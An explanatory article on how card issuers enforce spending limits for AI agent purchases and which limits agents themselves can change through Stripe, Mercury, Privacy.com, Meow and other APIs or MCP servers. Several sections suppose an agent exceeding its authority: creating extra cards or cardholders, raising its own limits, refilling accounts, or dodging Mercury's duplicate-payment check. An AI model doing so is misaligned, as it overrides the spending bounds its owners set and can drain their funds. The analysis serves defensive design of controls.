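# Issuer-enforced card limits and spending mandates for AI agent payments

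## How does a card payment work, and where can the issuer stop it?

An issuer-enforced card limit is a rule about what a payment card may buy. The bank that provides the card, or a company working for that bank, checks each attempted charge against the rule and declines any that break it. Online shoppers could get cards with such limits around 2000. The same limits now apply to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that work through tasks on their own and sometimes have to pay for things. The payments company Stripe sells cards for agents. Its developer guide, *Issuing for agents*, describes how a business can give each agent its own card, with a cap on each purchase, a monthly cap and a list of the kinds of shop where the card works.

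How much protection a cap gives depends on which company applies it and at what moment.

### The parties

Five parties take part in a typical purchase, and a sixth often decides whether to approve it. The cardholder is the person or business whose account pays. The merchant sells the goods. The acquirer is the merchant's bank or payment provider, which passes on the merchant's card charges and collects the money. The issuer is the bank that provides the card and is responsible for its payments. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and sets the rules. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) summarizes a briefing that Mastercard executives gave to Federal Reserve staff. The executives explained that Mastercard neither issues cards nor signs contracts with merchants. Banks do both, and each bank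 is responsible to the network for any company it hires to help.

The sixth party, the issuer processor, is one of those hired companies. It runs the issuer's authorization system and applies the card's limits. According to *Card transaction flow*, published by the issuing bank Cross River, the network sends each request to the issuer processor, and either the processor or the bank replies. Stripe does the processor's work for the cards it offers, so a limit that people attribute to "the bank" is often a setting in a processor's database.

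### One purchase of 75 dollars

Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a card with a limit of 100 dollars per authorization, and the agent orders 75 dollars' worth of printer paper from an online shop.

1. The agent enters the card number, expiry date and security code on the checkout page. The shop now knows what is in the basket, where it is going and what it costs. It knows nothing of the 100-dollar limit, or of what the company told the agent to buy.
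2. The shop sends an authorization request, which asks the issuer to approve 75 dollars and hold the funds. The request goes through the acquirer's processor to the network. The network reads the leading digits of the card number, which identify the issuer, and forwards the request to the issuer processor. The contents of the basket stay with the shop.
3. The issuer processor decides. In Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* the first checks are that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the spending rules allow the charge. A company can also have Stripe put the question to the company's own server, which gets two seconds to approve or decline. Here 75 is less than 100, so the answer is yes, and it travels back by the same route, typically within milliseconds. The shop learns that the issuer approved the charge, but not how much room the limit had left.
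4. Stripe sets aside 75 dollars of the company's balance. This is the hold. The shop has received no money yet.
5. The shop claims the money, a step called capture. Merchants usually send in their claims in batches, at least once a day, according to Herbst-Murphy. The claim passes through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, which matches it to the earlier authorization, drops the hold and posts the claimed amount to the cardholder's account. Only now does the issuer know what the paper finally cost.
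6. Settlement moves the money between the banks. The network does not send 75 dollars for printer paper. It adds up the issuer's charges and refunds and collects or pays the difference as a lump sum, while the records from the previous step tell each bank which purchases the sum contains. Stripe gives one to two days after the authorization as the usual time for a purchase to settle.

The issuer can therefore refuse the purchase at step 3, before it knows the final price. After that, it usually can't. Stripe warns developers that the amount of an authorization isn't final until capture, and that captures on an approved authorization "always succeed". When Herbst-Murphy wrote, Mastercard's rules similarly required an issuer to honor a claim that arrived on time, and even a late one if the account was still open and in good standing. If the company cancels the card an hour after step 3, it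 stops the agent's next purchase but still pays for the paper.

The remaining option is a dispute, in which the cardholder complains, the issuer sends a chargeback through the network to take the money back, and the merchant may contest it with evidence. A dispute can recover a loss, but it doesn't work as a limit because it happens after the money has gone and depends on someone noticing.

Some card payments don't have this gap between approval and final amount. Herbst-Murphy described US purchases with a PIN as using a single message both to request approval and to give the issuer everything it needs to post the charge. An agent filling in a web form normally enters no PIN, so its purchases go through the two-stage process.

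### What the issuer sees

The sample authorization request in Stripe's guide contains the amount, the merchant's name, city and country, and a merchant category code (MCC), a four-digit code for the merchant's type of business. Card messages also have a field for a merchant identifier, which is more consistent than the name because a shop can spell its name several ways. Some of these details are optional. Increase, another company offering card issuing to developers, lists only the card number, expiry date and amount as required.

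The payment request an issuer receives normally doesn't list the items being bought. The issuer can therefore limit an agent to 100 dollars, to one merchant or to office-supply shops, but not to printer paper. If the agent misreads its task and orders 75 dollars' worth of ink, the issuer receives the same request as it would for 75 dollars' worth of paper from the same shop.

A few specialized card programs do examine the purchase itself. Herbst-Murphy mentions cards tied to health savings accounts, where an extra check at authorization determines whether the purchase qualifies under US tax rules. For company fuel cards, Stripe receives details of the fuel, but some arrive after the driver has filled the tank, too late to refuse the payment. Each program depends on arrangements within its own industry, and an agent shopping on the open web can't count on anything similar.

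### Virtual cards and tokens

Agents seldom need a physical card. They can use a virtual card, which consists only of a number, an expiry date and a security code. American Express' *Virtual Cards 101* explains that a business can request virtual card numbers from its issuer and attach one or more to an existing account, each with its own limits on amount, merchant or lifetime. If each agent or task has a separate number, a thief who copies one can spend only what that number's limits allow, and the business can cancel it without affecting the others.

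In network tokenization, the card network replaces a card number with a substitute, called a token, and records which card the token stands for. The merchant stores and submits the token, and the network looks up the real card before passing the request to the issuer. The network can also tie a token to one merchant or device, which makes a stolen copy much less useful elsewhere. Visa and Mastercard now create tokens for agents. Stripe lists these as one way an agent can pay, along with virtual card details and Stripe's own Shared Payment Token, a limited-scope credential that the agent gives to a seller.

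Virtual cards and tokens are easy to confuse because both give the merchant an unfamiliar number. A virtual card is a number that the issuer creates and can attach limits to. A token stands in for a card, whether virtual or physical, and a token payment still requires a request to the issuer.

### Where limited-use numbers came from

The idea of giving a card number its own rules dates from the first years of online shopping, when the worry was theft. In their January 1999 US patent application, *Credit card system and method*, Flitcroft and O'Donnell proposed issuing cardholders extra numbers, each good for one purchase. They suggested keeping between five and ten valid at a time. Merchants would process them like any other card number without changing their equipment, which was the main practical advantage over the encryption schemes of the time.

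*Credit Cards System and Method Having Additional Features* (Flitcroft and Lyons, 2014), a later patent in the same family, explains why an early expiry date was too weak a rule. A rival scheme gave shoppers a substitute number that lasted, say, an hour, but a dishonest merchant could charge it repeatedly before it expired. The patent's limited-use number instead stops accepting new purchases once its use meets a condition, such as a single transaction or a total amount spent. The system checks each attempted purchase against the stored limits "at a central location", so the check doesn't involve the shopper's computer, which might be compromised.

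Orbiscom, a Dublin company, sold the technology under the name Controlled Payment Numbers. Its customers included MBNA, Discover and Citibank, according to American Banker's *Substitute Card Numbers Protect Online Shoppers* (2005). American Express announced its own disposable number, Private Payments, in September 2000. Accounts differ on how specific the rules could be at that time. American Banker's *First Data, Orbiscom Offer 1-Time Numbers* says issuers could let customers choose a dollar limit, an expiry date and a particular merchant site. *Pseudo Card Numbers* (2001), a white paper from the software vendor GPayments, says matching on merchant details was impossible because acquirers had no way to send a merchant's web address to the issuer. Both may be right, since GPayments' reason covers only web addresses and issuers could have matched on the merchant's name or identifier instead.

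The numbers never caught on widely with consumers. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called the adoption of one-time numbers "not a failure, but a big disappointment" in American Banker's *For Small Business Security, Disposable Card Numbers Stick Around*. American Express dropped Private Payments because too few cardholders signed up, its spokesperson said in American Banker's *Do Virtual Card Numbers Represent a Growing Market*. An executive whose company had sold a competing product said shoppers reported worrying about safety in surveys but wouldn't spend a few minutes downloading software or visiting a website to get a number. Mastercard still bought Orbiscom in 2009.

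That history is probably a poor guide to demand for agent cards. Shoppers were put off by having to fetch a new number for each purchase, but a business can automate that step with a single request to its processor.

### Who can spend, and who can set the limit

Two kinds of secret are involved when an agent pays by card, and they confer very different powers.

A payment credential is a card number or token that can be used to pay but not to change any limit. If the agent in the example tries to spend 500 dollars, the issuer processor declines the payment, and the agent cannot use its credential to raise the limit.

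An issuing credential lets whoever holds it create cards or change their limits. It can be an API key (a long password that one program uses to identify itself to another), a login or an open session. In Stripe's examples, it is the account's secret key. One short command signed with that key limits a card to 100 dollars per authorization and 1,000 dollars a month. The same command with larger numbers raises both limits, and Stripe tells developers they can update the controls at any time or remove them.

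So a 100-dollar limit binds an agent that holds only the card number. An agent that also holds the secret key can lift the limit and then spend, even though every check at the issuer works as designed. Which case applies depends on where the business keeps the key and what it lets the agent access, so you can't tell from the card alone.

The patents already separated changing a card number's limits from spending with it. One flowchart in Flitcroft and Lyons treats a request to update a number's conditions and an attempt to use the number as separate events, and another has the system authenticate users before they specify limits. Flitcroft and Lyons were thinking of a cardholder at home and a thief with a copied number. With an agent, the limit has to restrain the cardholder's own software, which may run on the same machine as the key.

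### A limit in the prompt and a limit at the issuer

The simplest way to limit an agent's spending is to write an instruction such as "never spend more than 100 dollars" into its prompt, the instructions that the language model reads before it acts. The limit then holds only if the model keeps track of the instruction, applies it correctly and gives it priority over everything else it reads, including web pages that may be written to make it spend more. There is no second check if the model fails at any of these.

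A limit in the agent's own code is firmer. If a program compares the price with 100 before it submits the order, persuasion won't make it skip the comparison. But the limit only applies to purchases that go through that program. An agent that can see the card number and control a browser may be able to type the number into a checkout page directly, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the comparison.

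The issuer's limit is attached to the card, so the processor applies it in the same way whether the agent misunderstood its task, got stuck in a loop, followed instructions on a malicious web page or leaked the card number to a thief. But the issuer sees only an amount, a merchant and a few codes, so it can't check whether a purchase follows a prompt such as "plain white paper, delivered by Friday, from whichever supplier is cheapest".

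A business can narrow that gap when Stripe sends its server an authorization request, which the server has two seconds to answer. Stripe's sample request includes notes that the business attached to the card when creating it: which agent holds the card, which customer order it is for, and which merchant the business intended. The server can look up the order and compare it with the purchase, but the business has to build that comparison itself. In the sample, the note has "supplier_acme" and the merchant's name is "Acme Supplies", so a check for identical text would refuse a legitimate purchase. The server is an outside check only if the agent cannot alter it.

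## What limits can an issuer put on an agent's card?

Each kind of limit compares one piece of information with a value the business stored earlier. This information comes from either the authorization request, such as the amount or the merchant's country, or the processor's records, such as the card's spending this month. Because each kind of limit checks different information, each misses different things.

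Stripe calls its main group of stored limits spending controls. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a business can attach them to one card or to a cardholder, which applies them across all of that cardholder's cards. They cover amounts, merchant categories and merchant countries. Stripe's developer changelog, *Dahlia* (2026), lists a card-presence control added in April 2026. A business can use it to refuse any charge where the card is presented in person, which limits an agent's card to online purchases.

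### The size of one purchase

A per-authorization limit caps the amount of a single authorization request. On Stripe, the business sets this maximum in the smallest unit of the card's currency, so 8000 means 80 dollars, and Stripe converts requests in other currencies before comparing them. Units are easy to get wrong. *Card spending controls*, from Solaris, a German bank that runs card programs for other companies, specifies amounts in euro cents but describes a setting of 20000 as a limit of 2,000 euros instead of 200.

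Stripe also sets its own limit of $10,000 per authorization. A business can't adjust this limit, but it can ask Stripe support to remove it. When limits overlap, the strictest one applies.

A per-authorization limit doesn't restrict the number of purchases, because the processor checks each request separately. An agent with a $100 limit can still make 50 purchases of $100 each.

Businesses that turn on Radar, Stripe's fraud-detection product, can also write a second set of conditions in Stripe's dashboard. Stripe's *Issuing authorization rules* explains that such a rule can block a charge outright, or block it and text the cardholder to ask whether the purchase was genuine. The second option is a poor substitute for a cap. In one of Stripe's examples, a business challenges purchases over 100 dollars. Stripe's fraud system challenges a 90-dollar payment anyway, and the cardholder confirms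 it. The cardholder then adds an item and pays 110 dollars, which goes through because the earlier confirmation still applies.

### Totals, and when they start again

A cumulative limit caps total spending on a card over a period. Tessl's *Issuing*, a third-party guide to Stripe's programming interface, lists the available periods as a day, a week, a month, a year and all time.

Stripe's daily, weekly and monthly spending limits reset at midnight UTC, which is 7 or 8 in the evening in New York and 4 or 5 in the afternoon in San Francisco, depending on the season. An agent with a limit of 500 dollars a day can spend 500 just before the reset and 500 just after it, for a maximum of 1,000 in any 24 hours. Stripe's guide for agents describes the same limits as covering "a rolling period", which would prevent that. The spending-controls page is more specific, so a business is safer planning for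 the midnight reset.

A rolling limit looks back a fixed length of time from each purchase, so the whole allowance doesn't reset at a set time. Solaris offers both calendar and rolling limits. Its `DAILY` limit covers a calendar day and its `HOURS_24` limit covers a 24-hour period, with similar pairs for hours, weeks and months. Cross River's *Velocity controls* describes rolling windows for days and weeks, but defines the monthly window as "Calendar month or rolling 30-day period" without specifying which applies. It's worth asking which one does, because a calendar-month limit can let an agent spend twice the monthly allowance within a few days around the end of a month.

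An all-time limit doesn't reset. At Cross River, restarting the lifetime total requires deleting the limit and creating a new one. An all-time limit suits a purchase whose price the business already knows. *Stripe Issuing*, a setup guide from Mercoa, which automates invoice payments, has businesses create a card for each invoice with an all-time limit equal to the amount due.

At Stripe, a card's spending total carries over to its replacement. If 300 dollars of a 1,000-dollar monthly limit has been spent when the business replaces the card, a new card with the same limit has 700 dollars left for the month. The total carries over only if the business records the new card as a replacement. Otherwise, the new card's total starts at zero, although spending on the old card still counts toward any limit on the cardholder.

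If a business sets no spending limits on a card, Stripe applies a default limit of 500 dollars a day, which its support staff can remove. As Stripe words it, the default covers only cards without spending limits, so a business that adds a limit of 400 dollars per authorization, intending to be stricter, appears to lose the daily cap. The card could then take any number of 400-dollar charges until the money runs out. A limit on one category may also remove the daily cap. Stripe's example limits fast-food spending to 40 dollars a week, but that limit doesn't block purchases at other shops.

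Solaris can similarly give cards default limits that only it can set, but a limit on an individual card overrides them. Solaris also sets other controls that its customers cannot override, so a business using Solaris needs to know which kind applies to its cards.

### The number of purchases

An agent stuck in a loop might place the same $3 order 100 times and stay well under a $500 spending limit. A cap on the number of purchases would stop it sooner.

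Cross River lets a business cap the number of transactions, the amount spent or both. In one example, a card accepts up to five in-store purchases or 500 dollars a day, whichever comes first. Cross River counts only approved transactions and subtracts any that the merchant reverses. Each Solaris limit caps either the number or the amount, so a business that wants both needs two limits.

Stripe's spending controls can't limit the number of transactions, but its authorization rules can block a charge based on how many transactions the card has had in the past hour, day, 7 days or 30 days. These counts include declined attempts, so an agent that keeps retrying a failed purchase uses up its transaction allowance at Stripe but not at Cross River.

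The same rules can use the total that Stripe has approved on the card over a recent period, which is the closest Stripe comes to a rolling cumulative limit. That total excludes the purchase being evaluated, so spending can exceed the threshold. For example, if a rule blocks charges once the past day's total reaches $500 and the per-authorization limit is $100, a card that has spent $499.99 can still make a $100 purchase, bringing the day's total to $599.99.

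### The type of shop and its country

A category rule compares the merchant category code in the request with a list. Stripe declines a request if its category is missing from an allowed list or appears on a blocked list. An allowed list is safer for an agent because it also declines categories that nobody thought about. Stripe's example is a travel agent's card that works only at airlines and hotels.

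A category rule can't distinguish a flight from a seat upgrade or gift card sold by the same airline. It can also block a purchase the business wants. If an online travel agency sells the flight, the charge may carry the agency's category code, and a card limited to airlines would decline it.

Country rules work the same way, using the seller's country, which may differ from where the goods will come from. Some issuers combine these rules with limits that Stripe's spending controls lack. For example, Pliant's *Country & Acceptance Method Controls* describes country lists for each card alongside existing controls on merchants, dates and times.

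### Merchant locks

A merchant lock narrows a card to one merchant. The difficulty is deciding what in the authorization request identifies that merchant.

Solaris can restrict a card to specific merchants by using the merchant's identifier, a code of up to 15 characters that arrives with each request. A business can list the identifiers it permits, but Solaris has no directory of them, so the business must get each one from the merchant or the merchant's bank. Solaris can also restrict a card by acquirer, which is much looser because it allows any merchant that uses that acquirer. Checkout.com, another processor, offers an identifier lock in *Controls*. A business can apply the lock to a single card or to a profile of shared rules, but it can't apply spending caps to a profile.

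This option has been harder to get at Stripe. In May 2026, Stripe's merchant-ID spending controls were in private preview, so a business had to ask for access. Stripe's public Ruby library had no merchant-ID setting among its spending controls in August 2026, and the company's roadmap for late 2026 to mid-2027 doesn't list one. Neither proves that the preview is still closed, but a business should confirm access with Stripe before designing around the feature.

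Stripe's authorization rules offer a way around this because they can already use the merchant's network identifier. The business stores the expected identifier in the notes attached to the card, and a rule blocks any charge where the merchant's identifier is different. Stripe warns that one merchant can have different identifiers on different card networks, so the business has to store the one for the card's network. Stripe's tool for testing rules against past transactions gives no results for this kind of comparison, but a business can test the rule on simulated purchases.

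An identifier lock works well for a regular supplier, but less well for a shop the agent has just found, when nobody at the business knows its identifier. A lock by name is easier to set up, but raw names are messy, so Stripe also derives a cleaner version that a rule can compare instead. For example, it turns "WAL-MART #4108" into "walmart.com". If the seller takes payments through an intermediary such as Square, Stripe can also derive the intermediary's name, as "squareup.com". A lock on that value would allow payments to every merchant on Square.

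A third design locks the card to whichever merchant charges it first, so nobody has to know the merchant's identifier in advance. Neither Solaris nor Checkout.com lists this setting. A business could probably build it on Stripe by having its own server copy the merchant's identifier into the card's notes after the first approved charge. The lock doesn't protect the first purchase, and if the agent starts at a fraudulent shop, it locks the card to that shop.

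### Single-use cards and expiry dates

Since March 2026, Stripe has let businesses choose how many payments a virtual card can make before Stripe cancels it. A limit of one makes the card single-use. Under Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a payment counts toward the limit when Stripe approves an authorization of more than 1 dollar. Declined attempts don't count, so an agent whose payment is declined for being too large can try again with a smaller order.

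Stripe treats authorizations of $1 or less differently because many merchants use them to test whether a card works and never collect the money. It counts such an authorization only if the merchant captures it. To prevent endless tests, Stripe allows a single-use card only one uncaptured authorization of this size and declines the next.

Test charges can cause problems for single-use cards from Spendesk, which sells software for managing company spending. The cards expire after the first authorization or settlement or, if unused, 15 days after someone opens the card details. A small test charge can also use up part of the card's budget and cause the real payment to fail, so Spendesk advises customers to request slightly more than the price.

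A single-use setting limits a card to one payment but doesn't cap the amount. If a merchant splits an order into several charges, Stripe approves the first and declines the rest, so the agent may receive only part of its order. After the card is canceled, the only charge that can still go through is one a merchant submits without asking for authorization, which network rules can oblige Stripe to pay.

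Expiry dates are too coarse for most agent tasks. Stripe's *The Card object* gives the expiry date only as a month and a year, and neither is listed among the settings for creating a card. To close a card sooner, a business can have its own server cancel it, but that server must be running at the right time. Alternatively, the business can write an authorization rule based on the number of days since the card was created, and Stripe will apply the deadline.

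### The balance, and the order of the checks

A prefunded card also can't spend more than the balance of the account behind it, even if its spending controls would allow the purchase. If the account has $1,000, Stripe declines a $1,200 purchase. Holds count against this limit too, since Stripe records each one as an entry in the account's balance.

The balance therefore limits how much an agent can spend when there are mistakes in the settings, including the missing daily cap described above. But all the cards on the account draw on the same money, so one agent can use up what another needs. If the business tops up the account automatically, the limit rises as the agent spends.

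A charge has to pass every check. Stripe applies the spending controls and the authorization rules before it sends a request to the business's own server, so the server can decline charges that Stripe would have allowed but can't approve one that Stripe has already declined. If an agent's charge breaks a spending control, Stripe never sends the server a request to decide on. To find out about these attempts, the business has to follow the separate notices that Stripe sends about declined authorizations.

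Cross River first checks the rules on how the account may be used, followed by those for the card. It then checks spending limits in the same order.

### "Book a flight under 400 dollars this week"

Suppose a manager gives an agent this instruction at noon on a Wednesday and wants to put it into a Stripe card. The manager has to decide what "this week" means, since it could refer to the booking or the trip. Stripe's rules have no field for a travel date, so only the booking date can become a limit. Taking the week to mean the next seven days, the settings could be:

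- For "under 400 dollars", an all-time limit of 39999 cents. A separate per-authorization limit would add nothing because any charge above 399.99 would also break the all-time limit.
- For "a flight", an allowed list containing only the airline category.
- For "book", a payment count of one, with in-person charges blocked.
- For "this week", a rule that blocks charges seven days after the card's creation.

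The destination and the passenger's name can't be included. Nor can a merchant lock, until the agent has chosen an airline.

If every rule holds, the most this card can be charged is $399.99. Other settings that look like reasonable translations of the same instruction allow much more. The table assumes that merchants capture only what Stripe approved and Stripe's running totals are up to date. The cards are not single-use unless noted.

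| Amount setting | Most for one card, in dollars | Most for five cards, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 399.99 all-time, on the cardholder | 399.99 | 399.99 |
| 399.99 all-time, on each card | 399.99 | 1,999.95 |
| 399.99 per authorization, single-use | 400.99 | 2,004.95 |
| 399.99 per week, on each card | 799.98 | 3,999.90 |
| 399.99 per day, on each card | 3,199.92 | 15,999.60 |
| None, so the 500-a-day default applies | 4,000 | 20,000 |
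| 399.99 per authorization only | The whole balance | The whole balance |

The weekly and daily figures reflect when the limits reset. Seven days starting at noon on a Wednesday span two calendar weeks and eight calendar dates, so the card gets two weekly allowances or eight daily ones. The single-use row includes an extra dollar because, under the test-charge exception, an airline could get approval for $1, then for $399.99, and capture both.

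Five cards can share one limit or each have their own. At Stripe, a limit on the cardholder is shared by all five cards if they belong to the same cardholder. At Solaris, a `CARDHOLDER` limit covers the cards together, while a `CARDHOLDER_CARDS` limit applies to each separately. Choosing `CARDHOLDER_CARDS` when a shared limit was intended would multiply the possible loss by five.

A shared all-time limit would also block next month's flight until someone raised it. The manager could instead put only 400 dollars in the account, which would cap the five cards' combined spending at 400 dollars under any row of the table. For tighter control, the agent could find the flight and report the fare, and the business could then create one card limited to that airline and that exact amount.

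## Which limits can the agent change itself?

An agent that holds only a card number can't change any limit. But many products connect the agent to the business's account so that it can fetch a card, check a balance or file a receipt. That connection may also let it loosen the card's limits or spend the money without using the card.

An agent usually connects in one of two ways. It can send requests to the company's API with a key, either directly or through a command-line program. Or it can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model call functions in other software. Whoever runs the MCP server chooses which functions, called tools, the agent can use. A company may allow an action through its API but not through its MCP server, so a promise that agents can't raise their own limits has to hold for each type of connection.

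### How ten cards defeat a 100-dollar cap

Suppose a business has $5,000 in an account and gives its agent a card with an all-time limit of $100. If the agent can pay only with that card, it can spend at most $100.

If an agent with a 100-dollar card limit can also create cards and read their numbers, it can make nine more with the same limit and spend 1,000 dollars in total. Fifty cards would empty the account. The issuer processor still applies the limit correctly, because no card exceeds 100 dollars. Allowing only one open card at a time wouldn't help, since the agent could spend 100 dollars, cancel the card and create another.

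A shared limit on the cardholder would stop the agent from raising its total spending limit by creating more cards, unless it can create cardholders too. It could then create ten cardholders with one card each, and each cardholder would have a separate limit. Only the account's balance would still cap the total, provided the agent can't move more money in.

So a cap binds an agent only if the agent can't do any of these things:

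- raise or remove the cap, or unfreeze a card that someone has frozen
- replace the card with one whose spending total starts at zero
- add cards that fall outside the cap, and pay with them
- reach other funds, for example by reading another card's number, sending a bank transfer or refilling the account behind the card

### Mercury's agent cards

Mercury, which provides online banking for businesses, introduced agent cards in August 2026. Its chief executive said customers had already been manually giving their agents ordinary virtual cards, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*.

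Mercury's *Agent cards* says that only a person using the web or mobile app can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it. Customers can't turn these restrictions off. The agent can fetch the card's number, expiry date and security code through the API or Mercury's command-line program.

Agents can't create agent cards but can create ordinary ones, as the same help article explains further down, so its earlier claim that an agent "can never create new cards" isn't quite right. By June 2026, Mercury's API let a customer's software create ordinary virtual cards, change their limits, and freeze and unfreeze them, but it didn't return their full numbers. Mercury's *Issue and manage cards via API* attributes this to PCI, the card industry's data-security rules, and says a secure way to get the numbers would follow. That arrived in August, but only for agent cards, according to Mason's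 *Vault API*, Mercury's announcement of the feature.

An agent can't get past its cap by creating a new Mercury card, because it would also need to read the card's number. Mercury lets software create ordinary cards but not read their numbers. Software can read the numbers of agent cards, but it can't create those cards.

Withholding the card number from the agent does less to protect a card that a merchant already has on file. Suppose an agent manages a company's online advertising, and the advertising platform charges an ordinary Mercury card with a limit of 1,000 dollars a month. Mercury's *Cards* describes adjusting the limits of existing cards through the API. If the agent's access covers card changes, the agent could raise the limit to 10,000 dollars and buy more ads without seeing the number. A new ordinary card may have no limit at all, since the limit is optional in Mercury's *Create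 a card*, but the agent couldn't pay with that card unless a person gave it the number.

Mercury also appears to distinguish people from agents by the route a request takes. An agent controlling a browser that is logged in to Mercury uses the route meant for people, and Mercury mentions no further check that would stop it. The restrictions therefore depend on the business keeping the agent away from logged-in sessions.

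### What else the same token can do

Mercury wants businesses to be able to give an agent API access while "ringfencing", in Mason's word, their total exposure to the agent cards they hand over. That may hold for card spending, but the rest of the account is also exposed unless the business restricts the API key, which Mercury calls a token.

Mercury's *Getting Started* describes three kinds of token. A read-only token can fetch data. A read-write token can also manage payees and start payments without an administrator's approval. A custom token has only the permissions its creator selected.

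With a read-write token, an agent can immediately send an ACH payment (an ordinary US bank transfer), a check, a domestic wire or a real-time payment. According to Mercury's *Send Money*, these payments skip the company's approval rules and rely instead on a list of permitted network addresses. The list helps against a thief who tries a stolen token from another location, but it doesn't restrain the agent, which would normally run on a permitted machine. Mercury's *Send money to a recipient* says such a payment "may require approval", but the newer *Send Money* explicitly rules this out.

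An agent with a 100-dollar card and a read-write token could therefore send away everything in the account. A single real-time payment can be as large as 10 million dollars, and the sender generally can't cancel it. To guard against accidents, Mercury blocks a second payment of the same amount to the same payee by the same method within 24 hours. The agent can get around this by including an instruction in the request to skip the check, or by changing the amount by a cent.

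The API can also move money between a business's own accounts. A business might keep only 100 dollars in the account behind an agent's debit card as a second limit on spending. If the agent's token allows transfers, the agent can refill that account, leaving only the card's own limit to restrict its spending.

Mercury has a second payment route that holds each payment until a person other than the token's creator approves it in the dashboard. A business can create a custom token that allows this route but not the direct one. Mason doesn't specify which permission an agent needs to read a card number, so the business would have to find out by trying the narrowest token first.

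Mercury's MCP server is stricter. As of November 2026, it had no tools for issuing or managing cards. A person must approve every payment or transfer inside Mercury, even if the company's policy doesn't require it, and agreeing in the chat with the agent doesn't count. Mercury also stops the agent from changing the amount of a budget linked to an active agent card.

Expense claims are an exception. The agent can approve them if the connected user has permission to, and Mercury then queues the payout with no further approval. In a company with a single administrator, an agent connected as that person could file a claim in their name and approve it. The payout would go to the administrator's account, though, so the agent couldn't easily spend it.

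The MCP server can't reveal card numbers either, so an agent that needs to type one into a checkout page has to use the API or the command-line program. The business therefore can't avoid the token question by choosing MCP.

### Stripe's MCP server

Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists the methods an agent can use. On 20 November 2026, the methods listed for Issuing, Stripe's card product, could only read data. An agent could use them to list cards and look up authorizations, transactions and disputes, but not to create a card or change a limit.

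Stripe's guide for agents, as it stood ten days later, describes broader access. If an account has access to "Issuing create methods" through MCP, its owner can ask an agent to create cardholders and cards. Most likely, every account with the MCP server gets the read methods, while Stripe opens the create methods only to some accounts, though the guide doesn't give the criteria. Alternatively, Stripe may have added card creation between the two dates. A business can check its own account by having the agent look for the create methods with the server's search tool.

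The ability to create cardholders matters as much as the ability to create cards, because it would let an agent escape a limit on the cardholder, as in the example of ten cardholders with 100 dollars each. Stripe doesn't mention whether a person must confirm each new card.

Stripe marks some other actions as needing a person's confirmation, including sending money, transferring it between balances and refunding a customer. The agent gives the user a link, and the user reviews and approves the details in Stripe's dashboard. Stripe then gives the agent an approval token, and the user tells the agent to try again. An unapproved request expires after 24 hours. Stripe doesn't mark adding a payee this way, so whoever confirms a payment needs to check the recipient as well as the amount. Stripe describes this process for agents that connect with a user's login, but doesn't make clear whether it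 also covers agents that connect with an API key.

A separate risk comes from agents that monitor spending. Stripe's guide suggests having an agent scan a card's transactions and freeze the card if something looks wrong, or follow a budget and adjust the card's limit. The example commands use the account's secret key, so an agent that used them to monitor its own purchases could also change its own limits. A business can use a separate agent for monitoring, or let the shopping agent raise an alert and have an ordinary program that holds the key freeze the card.

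### Agents that order their own cards

Privacy.com sells virtual cards and has a connector for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Anthropic's directory entry for the connector, *Privacy.com*, lists ten tools, including `create_card`, `get_pan`, `unpause_card` and `update_card_spend_limit` (PAN means primary account number, the full card number). An agent with these four tools can raise a card's spending limit, unpause a card, or create multiple cards and read their numbers.

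The entry doesn't mention a person approving these calls. The app may still ask the user for permission, because programs that connect to MCP servers can have a setting for this, which Stripe advises its own customers to turn on. But that setting belongs to the software that runs the agent, and Stripe explicitly treats it as separate from the confirmation in its own dashboard. Without evidence of a similar confirmation at Privacy.com, a business should assume that the connector can change the limits without a person's approval.

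Privacy.com also offers a card that locks to the first merchant to charge it, according to its developer reference, *Create card*. The lock doesn't restrict where this agent shops, because the agent can create a new card for the next merchant.

Meow, a financial technology company that offers business accounts, also lets agents create cards. A *Create Card* request names a merchant, a spending limit of up to 25,000 dollars and a short explanation of the purchase. The reference gives no maximum number of cards, and ten cards at the highest limit would total 250,000 dollars. Meow's *Update Card* requires the same permission, `cards:write`. A key with that permission can unfreeze a card it created, replace its spending limits or clear its category restrictions. A business that gives an agent this permission to create cards therefore also lets it loosen the restrictions on those cards.

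Meow's API reference has a call that retrieves the full card number, so an agent with an API key should count as able to read it. According to Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026), the agent never sees the number. It gets a reference to the card, and the customer looks up the number in the dashboard. Both could be accurate if the article describes the MCP connection and the API reference describes direct use of the API.

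Two of Meow's controls would address the problem of many cards. The customer can stop agents from creating cards, and can set a daily limit that covers everything one agent does. With a daily limit of 100 dollars, an agent with ten cards could still spend only 100 dollars a day. This works only if the agent can't change the daily limit. Meow's API key permissions include `banking:limits:write`, and the card references don't explain which limits it covers, so an agent's key shouldn't have it. Other permissions allow ACH transfers, wires and cryptocurrency payments.

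Meow's cards expire after 60 minutes by default and after a day at most, but according to the reference, Meow doesn't revoke them automatically and the customer should do so. If the customer leaves this to the agent, the deadline depends on the agent revoking the card.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has agent cards in early access. According to its *Virtual cards for AI agents*, an agent requests a card and proposes a spending limit, allowed categories and expiry, and the issuer checks the request against the company's policies. Each card is for one agent and one transaction. Ramp doesn't explain whether an agent can change the limit after receiving a card, or how many cards an agent can request.

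Ramp also advises buyers that a product is "not built for agents" if someone has to log in to a dashboard to adjust a policy. Mercury presents the same requirement as the reason its cards are safe to hand over. The two companies are solving different problems. A business that creates thousands of cards a day needs software to set the limits, but that software can be separate from the agent that spends the money.

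As a compromise, Reap, another provider of business accounts, lets businesses require approval for new cards. A request to create a card then returns the status "pendingApproval" instead of a card. The agent can still request a card when it needs one, but it can't spend on it until someone approves the request.

### The products compared

The table shows what the agent's own connection allows. The dates are those on which the documentation read as described.

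| Product and connection | Date | Create a card | Raise a limit | Unfreeze a card | Read card numbers | Move money another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, API | 11 August 2026 (cards), 15 November 2026 (payments) | Ordinary cards only | Ordinary cards only | Ordinary cards only | Agent cards only | Yes, with a read-write token |
| Mercury, MCP | 18 November 2026 | No | No | No | No | After a person approves, except expense claims |
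| Stripe, MCP | 20 and 30 November 2026 | On some accounts | No method listed | No method listed | Not stated | After a person confirms |
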